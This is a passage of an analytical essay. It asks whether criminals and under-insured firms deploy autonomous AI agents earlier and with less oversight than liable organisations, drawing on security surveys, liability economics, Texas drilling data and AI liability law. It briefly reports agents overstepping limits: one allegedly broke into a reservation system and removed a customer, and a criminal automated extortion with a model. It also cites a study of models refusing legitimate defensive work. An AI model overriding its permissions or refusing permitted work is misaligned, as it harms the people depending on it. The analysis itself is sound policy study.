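# Why careless actors may deploy autonomous agents faster than responsible ones

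## The claim and who it is about

An autonomous AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other computer systems without a person approving each step. Writers on AI and security often claim that criminals and reckless users will deploy such agents sooner, and watch them less closely, than organisations that would have to answer for the damage. The argument depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a criminal's agent tries to break into a company and fails, the criminal loses a little computing time and the agent can move on to the next company. If a hospital's network-security agent mistakes the patient-records server for an infected machine and shuts it down, doctors lose access to the records, patients may come to harm, and somebody at the hospital has to explain why the agent was allowed to do that. The hospital therefore has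 good reason to wait until the agent is more reliable or to have staff approve every shutdown, while the criminal has much less reason to wait or to supervise the agent.

The intuition is plausible. Testing it is harder, because several of the words in it can mean more than one thing.

### Agents and the people who deploy them

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model takes in the task, looks up what it needs, makes a plan and chooses an action, such as scanning a network. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. The survey also sorts systems into four levels of autonomy, from Level 0, where the system only makes recommendations, to Level 3, where it does a whole job with little or no human involvement. The levels describe what a system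 is permitted to do rather than how skilled it is. The same model can power a cautious assistant and a fully autonomous agent, and the only difference may be whether a human has to approve its actions. The claim about careless actors is also about permission, because it predicts what people will let their agents do.

Careless actors, as the term is used here, do not weigh the harm their agents may do to other people. Some are criminals, who deploy agents to steal, extort or break in. Others are reckless users, who have lawful aims but take too little care, like a start-up that lets an agent edit its customers' data with nobody checking. A criminal can be careless in this sense and still plan carefully to avoid arrest. A responsible actor is a person or organisation that expects to answer for the harm its agent does, and weighs that harm before deploying.

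If "careless" just means "deploys agents without enough checks", then careless actors deploy agents with fewer checks by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. To be worth testing, the claim has to identify its actors by whether a victim could find and sue them, and whether they have money or a reputation to lose. It is then an open question whether actors who are hard to sue or have little to lose behave differently from others.

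Defenders, meaning organisations that protect their own or their customers' computer systems, are the usual example of responsible actors, and many of them fit the description. But Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, separate a small group of "leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, from a much larger group of "trailing-edge" ones that run old software and treat security as one priority among many. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. When thieves take customer data from a trailing-edge firm, the customers bear much of the harm and the firm is rarely liable for it. Such a firm may well be slow to adopt a defensive agent out of neglect, whereas the claim supposes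 that slow adopters are being careful. Slow adoption by defenders is therefore weak evidence that fear of liability is holding them back.

Attackers are also a mixed group. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. State attackers have to consider their superiors, lawyers and diplomats. Security testers routinely attack systems too, with the owners' permission. Most of the available evidence compares attack with defence, so it only roughly shows how careless actors compare with responsible ones.

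### Three meanings of "faster"

A criminal gang could be faster than a bank by starting to use agents earlier, handing them a larger share of its work, or letting them act with less human approval. It can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on the others. For example, the bank might have started a year before the gang and run far more agents, but have an analyst approve everything they do, while the gang lets one agent run unsupervised for a weekend and does all its other work by hand.

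Evidence that measures one of these is easy to mistake for evidence of all three. The clearest numbers concern approval. Shahriar and colleagues classified 82 systems from the research literature, leaving out those that served both attack and defence:

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems (of 47) | Defensive systems (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make recommendations only | 0 | 5 |
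| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of a job, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Carry out a whole job with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

That is 83% of the offensive systems at the highest level of autonomy, against 14% of the defensive ones. The gap is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because these are research systems, built by people who publish under their own names and are in much the same position whichever side they build for. The difference more likely reflects where the agents run. Offensive prototypes often run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), where a mistake breaks nothing important. Defensive tools are meant for live networks, and Shahriar and colleagues attribute their designers' restraint to operational risk, not lack of capability. So the table supports the idea that people grant more autonomy where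 mistakes do little harm. It doesn't show when anyone started using agents in earnest, and it doesn't cover criminals.

Even "a whole job" can be an overstatement, because a criminal needs to do more than break in. In the same survey, 50 papers covered exploitation, the step of using a flaw to get in, but only 2 covered staying hidden in a network afterwards and only 3 covered getting stolen data out.

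### What a failure costs, and who pays

When an agent goes wrong, whoever deployed it usually bears some of the loss directly, through wasted computing, deleted files or a day without email. All deployers are exposed to these losses, but only some also risk liability or damage to their reputation. Liability means fines or compensation owed to other people, and a damaged reputation can drive away customers and make partners wary.

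A failed attempt often costs an attacker little money. Shahriar and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which an agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known software flaws, at about $8.80 per success. At that price, an attacker can afford a few failures. Lohn notes, however, that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's intentions, tools and infrastructure to the target.

Criminals seldom pay compensation, because their victims either can't find them or find that they are judgment-proof, the economists' term for having nothing to collect. They do face prison, and Murphy and Stone think this threat deters more attacks than a purely economic model would predict. But the threat is tied to the attack itself, so someone who already risks prison for a planned theft adds comparatively little to that risk if the agent also wrecks a database by accident. The exception is a very serious accident.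 Lohn suggests that criminals who shelter in a friendly country hold back somewhat because they know their hosts will tolerate only so much, and an agent that shut down a hospital by mistake might exceed that limit.

If an agent deletes a reckless user's own files, the user bears the whole loss, which ought to teach some caution. The user is also formally liable for harm to others, but may not have thought about it or may be unable to pay. The user may also have little reputation to lose.

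A responsible actor bears all of these burdens, and inside an organisation, individual employees bear them too. For example, Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security start-up Permiso, says in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* that people who take down the chief executive's email worry about getting fired.

A party that keeps the gains from a risk while the losses spread across many others will take too much risk. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, states this old economic principle in an interview with Google Cloud, *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026). He was talking about legitimate companies that find it cheaper to get hacked than to defend themselves properly, so the principle applies to negligent firms as well as reckless criminals.

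This also complicates the hospital example. A hospital that shuts down its own records server suffers a large loss even if no patient sues and no newspaper reports it, so it would hesitate to trust the agent even in a country with no liability law. If attackers deploy agents faster than hospitals do, that does not show that liability or reputation is the reason. A cleaner test would compare two actors who use agents for the same job, one with a lot to lose if a third party gets hurt and one with very little.

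### Who has made the claim

Published versions of the claim mostly compare attackers with defenders and discuss liability only briefly. *Why Cyber Attackers Benefit More from AI Technology than Defenders*, by the security strategist Rosenquist, comes closest to the full claim. Rosenquist argues that attackers adopt risky, unvetted tools much earlier because they don't much care whether the tools cause harm, and so can use them with impunity. Defenders have to test first, since a faulty security tool can destroy data just as an attacker would. Rosenquist also argues that companies only pay for a defensive tool once there is a problem to solve, so attackers have to be succeeding somewhere first. That would make defenders lag even if nobody were ever liable for anything. Rosenquist gives no dates or counts, and the only example is AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people).

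Other authors reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that defenders in critical sectors lack standard methods for checking that an AI tool is reliable enough to use, while attackers don't need such checks. They leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Lee (2025), in *From Asymmetry to Parity*, blames privacy and AI regulations that bind defenders but not attackers. According to Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames the way organisations work, because attackers face technical questions with right answers while defenders have to settle budgets, approvals and who takes the blame.

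Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) make the most dramatic version of the claim in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They warn that agents threaten to tip the balance completely towards attackers, and that cheap expertise will give average criminals an "outsized advantage". They base their argument on speed, scale and cost, and say almost nothing about who answers for damage. Their examples are less one-sided than the warning, and do not show criminals clearly ahead on the first meaning of "faster". They list a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to automate break-ins and extortion, a case made public in August 2025. But they also list the company XBOW, whose AI system had topped a leaderboard for lawful bug hunting in June, and the seven teams in a US government contest who found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing.

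Lohn is the most reserved of these authors. He collects nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, and deliberately does not weigh them against each other. Two of the arguments favouring attackers, that defence needs reliability and that it has more bureaucracy, come close to the claim. The arguments favouring defenders include that attackers have to get past every layer of defence and that attacking is illegal nearly everywhere.

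Policy institutes tend to hedge this claim. The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can fix them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes only that criminal adoption "may outpace" defensive use in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*.

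Many writers make this claim, but it has less independent support than their number suggests. Schneier appears twice, and Bengio and colleagues cite Lohn as well as Murphy and Stone. The arguments are mostly about incentives, and none of the writers counts how many criminals and how many companies are running agents.

### What would count against it

The most direct evidence against the claim would be criminals who were slow to adopt autonomous agents. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers this possibility but argues against it. Attacks need stealth and discipline, and an attacker may not want to depend on a tool that is expensive, unpredictable or prone to failure. The paper replies that imperfect tools spread anyway once they cut costs, as ready-made phishing kits did, so low uptake cannot last. That may be right, but the claim is about who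 moves first, so if criminals remain slow to adopt agents for long enough, the delay has to count as evidence against it.

Defenders might also deploy agents earlier than attackers. Lawfare, an outlet that covers security law and policy, reports that Anthropic has restricted a strong model to a small group of defenders, while OpenAI gives vetted defenders tiered access to a special version of its own. If the best models reach defenders first, the claim that attackers deploy earlier may be wrong. Attackers could still hand more of their work to agents and require less human approval, since, as Lawfare points out, neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into working defences where the need is greatest. Some proponents of the claim expect the attackers' lead to be temporary. Rosenquist predicted that defensive tools would restore some balance by the end of 2026, and Schneier thinks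 defenders will probably have the advantage in the long term.

The gap in deployment speed might also be real but have a cause other than legal liability. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that AI models with safety training often refuse legitimate defensive work, including 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack. The study looked at requests typed by people, who can rephrase and try again. Extending the finding to agents is a projection, but a reasonable one, because an agent that meets a refusal halfway through an incident may fail without alerting anyone. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Refusals would slow defenders down even if no court ever awarded damages, so any evidence for the claim has to rule out this effect or at least allow for it.

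If companies with legal departments, well-known names and enough assets to pay for harm give agents as much freedom to act as an anonymous hobbyist does, then being accountable for harm is not making those companies as cautious as the claim implies.

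## Actors who cannot pay or cannot be found

Liability makes a deployer more careful only if the deployer expects to pay. A small firm may own far less than the damage its agent could cause, so it knows it will never have to pay the full amount. A criminal may have plenty of money but expect that nobody will trace the agent back to them. Economists modeled how such people behave in the 1980s. They were thinking of drivers, factories and nuclear plants, but their models don't depend on the kind of machine that does the damage.

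### Why limited assets lead to less care and more activity

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard treatment. It defines "judgment-proof" to include anyone who can't pay their full liability, not just people with nothing. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

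In the model, a person or firm (the injurer) chooses a level of care x, measured by what the care costs. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does a fixed amount of harm, L, to a victim who could not have prevented it. The efficient level of care minimises

x + p(x)L

which is the cost of the care plus the expected harm. Beyond that level, another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

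Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. An injurer with enough money to pay in full minimises x + p(x)L, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the harm. This leads it to choose the efficient level of care. An injurer whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. Avoiding an accident saves it only y, so it spends less on care. Shavell proves that care falls as assets fall, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

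Limited assets also distort the level of activity, meaning whether and how much the injurer does the risky thing. An activity worth b to the injurer is worthwhile for society only if b is greater than x + p(x)L, but the injurer goes ahead whenever b is greater than x + p(x)y, which is a lower threshold. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars of losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

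A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, reduces the problem. Care only lowers the chance of having to pay under strict liability, but enough care removes the liability altogether under negligence. Some injurers who couldn't pay for the whole harm, and who would take too little care under strict liability, therefore take full care under negligence. Shavell credits this point to Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). A negligence rule doesn't prevent excess activity, though. Careful injurers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so even rich ones engage in the activity too often.

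### Paying up to a limit and seldom paying at all

For years economists used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" more or less interchangeably. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes them. A judgment-proof injurer pays in full for small accidents but only up to a limit for large ones. Victims often fail to find or sue a disappearing defendant, who therefore pays, on average, only a fraction of the harm, whatever the size of the accident.

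The problem with reckless users of AI agents is usually that they cannot pay for the harm they cause. A start-up has a registered address and a bank account, and its customers know whom to sue, but it may have little money. Criminals are usually hard to find. Some actors present both problems, since an anonymous hobbyist is hard to find as well as poor, and many criminals have no savings to seize.

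An example with invented figures shows how both problems affect the decision to deploy. An agent does a job that earns its deployer $40,000, with a 6% chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm to other people. Spending $20,000 on care, such as testing and human checks, cuts that chance to 1%. The law imposes strict liability. The example compares a firm that can pay the full $1,000,000, a firm with assets of $200,000, and a criminal who has to pay in only one case out of 100.

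| Who deploys the agent | Average payment if harm occurs | Total cost without care | Total cost with care | Profit from the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent firm | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm with $200,000 | $200,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 |
| Criminal who pays in 1 case out of 100 | $10,000 | $600 | $20,100 | $39,400 |

The solvent firm deploys the agent with care, while the other two deploy it carelessly and make more money. A careless deployment earns $40,000 and does $60,000 of harm to others on average.

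Under strict liability, care cuts the chance of an accident by five percentage points, so it pays for itself once 5% of the firm's assets reaches $20,000, which happens at $400,000. Under negligence, a careful firm spends $20,000 and owes nothing, while a careless one has an expected loss of 6% of its assets, so care pays for itself at about $333,000. A firm with $350,000 would therefore take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

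That advantage may disappear in actual court cases. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent injurer can often avoid liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the example, one in six of the careless firm's accidents would have happened anyway. If the firm owes nothing for those, it risks only 5% of its assets by being careless, and the threshold goes back up to $400,000.

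A less profitable agent shows how limited assets affect the decision to deploy. Suppose the job earned only $25,000. Under strict liability, the solvent firm would not deploy the agent, because its cost would be $30,000 even with care. The firm with $200,000 would still deploy carelessly and make $13,000. A firm with $450,000 would take full care, but because its own cost would be only $24,500, it would deploy an agent that does more harm than good and that nobody should be using yet.

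In this simple setting, it makes no difference why a deployer pays too little. The criminal behaves exactly like a firm with $10,000 in the bank, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this equivalence holds whenever the size of the harm is fixed and care affects only its probability. The equivalence fails when the size of the harm varies. If the agent does only $100,000 of harm, the firm with $200,000 pays all of it and so has the same incentives as a solvent firm, while the criminal still expects to pay 1%.

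It also breaks down when care limits the damage rather than preventing accidents. Say a deployer can restrict which systems the agent can reach, so that an accident is just as likely but does $400,000 of harm instead of $1,000,000. This would save the solvent firm $36,000 on average. It would save the firm with $200,000 nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it. A richer deployer who had to pay in only one case out of five would save $7,200 on average, and so would still have reason to buy restrictions that cost less than that. Poor firms thus have particularly little reason to invest in backups, narrow permissions and other measures that make accidents less harmful.

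### From less care to earlier use

Neither model includes time, so getting from "less careful" to "faster" takes another step. The following calculation illustrates that step, again with invented numbers.

Suppose deployers can't pay for precautions and can only wait while developers make the agent more reliable. The chance that a job ends in $1,000,000 of harm starts at 24% and halves every six months. Each job still earns $40,000, and a deployer starts as soon as a job earns more than the deployer expects to pay out. The solvent firm starts after 15.5 months, when the chance of harm has fallen to 4%. The firm with $200,000 starts after 1.6 months, when the chance is 20%. The criminal starts on the first day, when the expected payment is $2,400, and would run even an agent that was certain to do the harm, because the expected payment would still be only $10,000.

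The lag between the two firms has a simple formula:

lag = halving time × log₂(L/y)

In this example, the lag is 6 × log₂(5), or 13.9 months. It depends on how many times larger the possible harm is than the poorer firm's assets, and on how quickly agents improve. As long as the poorer firm has to wait at all, the agent's earnings and initial failure rate don't affect the lag. If the harm were $10 million, and the richer firm could pay that too, the lag would grow to 34 months. If failures halved every three months instead of every six, it would shrink to 7 months. Faster progress in reliability therefore shortens the lag, but early deployers still start with agents that are just as unreliable as they would be if progress were slower.

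The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice.

The formula assumes that everyone earns the same from the agent. A bank may earn far more from a working agent than a petty thief does, and would then deploy one sooner than the formula predicts. An unreliable agent may also fail at the job and earn its deployer nothing.

This calculation assumes that the deployer suffers no loss of its own, which is wrong for a hospital that shuts down its own records server. If an accident costs each firm $100,000 on top of what it owes to others, and bankruptcy doesn't wipe out that extra loss, the solvent firm waits 16.3 months and the poorer firm 5.1. The lag between them falls from 13.9 months to 11.2. A criminal whose agent runs on other people's systems risks less of this kind of loss.

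It also assumes that a deployer who waits loses only the jobs it skips. A firm that expects a competitor to take its customers in the meantime will start before the 15.5 months are up, possibly almost as early as a poor firm would, even if it could and would pay for all the harm.

The result is more reliable on which deployer starts first than on how many months earlier it starts. If two deployers differ only in that one pays for less of the harm it causes, that deployer will start at the same time as the other or earlier.

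### Exceptions

Some poor injurers take too much care. Shavell's model assumes that care doesn't use up money that victims could later claim, which fits a driver watching the road better than a firm paying for testing. Beard (1990) showed that this difference matters, and *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson 2002) explains why. A firm that an accident would bankrupt loses all its remaining money if one happens, so a dollar spent on care costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x on care. This discount can lead the firm to spend more on care than is efficient.

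The discount is tiny when accidents are rare. In the worked example, with a 1% chance of harm, it takes $200 off the $20,000 cost of care and lowers the threshold at which care pays from $400,000 to $396,000. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, narrow the exception further. Over-precaution arises only when care makes accidents less likely, not when it just limits the damage, and the poorest injurers still take too little care. They also describe a firm that gives up on limiting damage and spends heavily on preventing accidents instead. An AI company in that position might test its agent exhaustively but keep no backups.

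The cost of lawsuits makes very poor injurers even less careful. Miceli and Segerson show that if an injurer's assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, the victim won't sue and the injurer takes no care. A penniless firm with a known address then has about as little reason to take care as a criminal nobody can find.

Reckless small firms may be rarer than the calculations above suggest, because those calculations assume that deployers care only about averages, and the owner of a small firm may dread losing everything. An owner who cares only about averages and whose whole wealth is $200,000 would pay about $10,000 to cut the chance of losing it from 6% to 1%. An owner whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common textbook model of risk aversion, would pay about $19,700, which is nearly the price of the care. Shavell expects risk-averse injurers who have just enough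 to pay for the harm to take more than the efficient level of care. But richer firms can also be risk-averse, and they have more to lose, so risk aversion may delay both small and rich firms without closing the gap between them.

Prison can punish people even if they have no money. Shavell suggests that it may deter people who would not be careful if only their assets were at stake, though he notes that it is expensive for society. It should work much better on reckless users than on criminals. In the worked example, the firm with $200,000 would find care worthwhile if its owner, who is easy to find, also faced a personal punishment as bad as losing another $200,000. The criminal who pays in one case out of 100 would need to face a punishment as bad as losing $40 million, on top of any sentence for the crime itself.

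### Firms that arrange not to be able to pay

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) studies firms that deliberately put their assets out of reach of lawsuits. Its first example is New York taxis, whose accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. A cab owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, the licence to operate, worth about $275,000. Many owners had borrowed so much against their medallions that victims who won in court found little left to seize. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each. One victim, left permanently disabled, won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000.

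In Che and Spier's simplest example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 from it. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. The lender gets paid before any victims do, so an accident costs the entrepreneur only the $200. That still justifies some care, because $18 of effort that reduces the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% saves the entrepreneur $20 on average. But the entrepreneur can borrow $200 against the future earnings and spend it straight away. An accident then costs the entrepreneur nothing, so the $18 of effort is no longer worthwhile. In their full model, a firm that could have paid for all the harm may borrow so much that it no longer can.

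A company that wanted to try a risky agent could do something similar by running it from a subsidiary that rents its computing power and owns almost nothing. It is unclear how often companies in other industries do this. Che and Spier cite a study that attributes a 20% increase in the number of small US corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large corporations handing their risky work to small ones. They also cite a study of oil spills, which found that higher liability led oil companies to bring more of the work in-house. If AI companies follow the first pattern, we can infer little from a parent company's wealth about how careful its agents' legal owners will be.

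### Texas oil and gas drillers

The best available test of these ideas is a study of oil and gas firms in Texas, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019). A firm there could go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up its wells. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every firm to obtain a bond or similar cover for damage its own assets could not pay for.

Many of these firms were judgment-proof. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, four-fifths of them had annual revenues below about $1.05 million. He values the contamination of a single water source at about $4.3 million, based on what Texan households would pay to prevent it. If the theory is right, the new law should have affected small firms much more than large ones.

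The timing of the law makes it possible to check. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm only had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name, had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that didn't yet, in the same month and with the same oil price. For firms leaving the industry, he looked for a jump when the requirement arrived:

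| Size of firm | Left in the year before | Left in the year the rule took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

This is the pattern Shavell's model predicts. The smaller the firm, the more likely it was to leave once it had to cover its own risks, and the largest firms barely reacted. Some of the firms that left may have been about to close anyway, since fewer firms than usual left in the following year. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such law, gives similar results, so a national shock is an unlikely explanation.

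Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed also produced about 5% less when they had to get their bonds. Renewing a licence in the three years before or the three years after had no measurable effect on output. Most of the lost production moved to other firms. The smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases (the rights to drill on particular sites) that year, compared with 9.0% in nearby years, and larger firms with better environmental records took over much of the production.

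The environmental effects were also large. Firms that left the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

These figures are less certain than the ones on exit and output because they mostly compare Texas before and after the change. Boomhower also couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms. Violations, at least, followed the expected pattern. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports a clear drop among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones.

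It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from firms taking more care. The American Economic Association notes that the firms with the worst records left the market, which would have lowered the violation rate even if the remaining firms had changed nothing. The study therefore gives strong support to the prediction about activity and less clear support to the prediction about care.

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) suggests that the risk can also move from rich firms to poor ones. It followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas well transfers between 1992 and 2023, and found that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. The wells produced about as much afterwards, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. For wells that had stopped producing, the gap after five years was 5 percentage points, according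 to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Some of the sales have an innocent explanation, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well going for longer. But a large firm also gets rid of a cleanup bill when it sells a nearly exhausted well to a buyer close to bankruptcy.

In Boomhower's model, firms that can escape the cost of accidents drill poor sites that would not be worth drilling if they had to pay in full. A reckless user who runs an AI agent before it is reliable enough is making much the same decision, with an immature agent in place of a poor site. So although Boomhower did not study how quickly firms adopt a new technology, the evidence from Texas that small firms stop doing marginal projects once they have to cover the risk is a good reason to expect reckless users to deploy early.

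The Texan remedy would be harder to apply to agents. The Commission could refuse to renew a driller's licence, and the driller could not move the wells while the Commission decided. Texas law also puts the state's cleanup costs ahead of even secured lenders, which blocks the taxi owners' tactic of borrowing against everything they own. People who run agents generally need no licence and can move an agent to a rented server in another country within minutes.

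The study is also much more relevant to reckless users than to criminals. Every driller in it was named and licensed and worked at a known location, so the Texas records show what happens when firms can't pay, but not how people behave when nobody can find them.

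## How liability affects firms that can pay

The Texas drillers show what firms do when they can't pay for their accidents. The claim that careless actors may deploy agents faster also depends on firms that can pay holding back. In Shavell's model they do, as long as they have to pay for all the harm they cause. But American and European law rarely makes a firm pay for all the harm its agent causes, and courts have only begun to decide which rules apply to agents.

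### Negligence and defective products

The default rule in the United States is negligence, according to *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025). A victim has to show that whoever built or used the agent failed to act as a reasonable person would. Under one test, named after the judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company whose agent deletes a customer's database could therefore owe nothing if it had tested the agent properly and had staff check the riskier actions.

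The law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed for Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while norms for reasonable safety practice are still emerging.

Victims may also struggle to prove that carelessness caused the harm. Even a well-built agent makes mistakes, so it can be impossible to show that more care would have prevented a particular one. Herbosch suggests an approach from medical malpractice, where courts multiply the damages by the probability that carelessness caused the harm. In the earlier example of the $1,000,000 accident, proper care would have prevented five out of six of the careless firm's accidents, so the firm would pay five-sixths of the harm each time.

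Companies that make agents also face product liability. A manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a flaw in how a product was built, such as a faulty sensor. For injuries caused by the design, it is generally liable only if it could reasonably have made the product safer, a standard close to negligence. Most of an AI system's mistakes come from its training, and Herbosch says courts usually treat those as design problems. Makers must also warn users about dangers, and a user who understood the warning but deployed the agent recklessly is easier to hold responsible. For example, a bank whose risk department has recorded the agent's error rate may find it hard to claim that it didn't know the risk.

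### Who answers for an agent's actions

A man in Australia told his AI agent to get him into a full exercise class. The agent allegedly broke into the reservation system and removed another customer to make room. According to Axios, responsibility in such cases could fall on the user, the company that customised and deployed the agent, the cloud provider or the maker of the model.

An employer normally pays for harm that a worker carelessly does on the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the worker well. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, a firm could no longer defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent thoroughly. According to an analysis by the law firm Venable, summarised in *Legal Framework for AI Agent Liability Remains Undefined*, the law on people who act for others does not clearly cover AI systems, because they have no legal status of their own. In *AI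 and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that this law should cover AI systems. They discuss a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries, and reason that a company would be liable if it had hired human writers who made the same mistakes.

In the best-known decision against a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the decision rests on ordinary negligence and doesn't settle whether a firm is liable for an AI agent's actions as it would be for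 an employee's. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, not an agent that could book flights.

A California statute now bars the airline's argument. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, reports that since January 2026 a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI itself caused the harm. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

A prominent agent case of 2026 moved some of the risk from the vendor to the user. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts for them, and won a federal injunction against the agent in March. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*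 (2026) concludes that the user might therefore be the one breaking hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

That ruling leaves many questions open, because it concerned only a preliminary injunction and the agents were acting on behalf of human users. The federal hacking statute requires intent, and law firms quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has considered how to find intent when an AI program causes an intrusion by itself. In employment law, a vendor may share the risk. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the maker of a screening tool, on the theory that the maker had acted as the employers' agent.

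### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is stricter on makers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

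The directive also makes it easier to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge.

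But the directive covers a narrow set of losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs, but a company can't claim if an agent wipes its production server. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that purely financial losses aren't covered either, and that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. The directive prevents makers from using a contract to escape their liability under it, but it doesn't stop a bank from shifting purely financial losses to clients by contract, though national law might.

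The directive applies to makers, importers and other suppliers. A hospital that uses an agent it bought is normally not liable under it, but a hospital that builds its own agent, or substantially modifies somebody else's, counts as a manufacturer. A second proposed directive would have helped victims sue over AI more generally. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew this proposal in 2025 and that in October 2026 the European Parliament was still arguing about whether to revive it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have raised the question of who pays when an agent does harm during testing, before it is sold.

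### Why an unsettled rule can delay a firm more than a known cost

A firm can budget for a known liability cost. If it doesn't know what the cost will be, it may do better to wait and find out, even if the average cost is the same.

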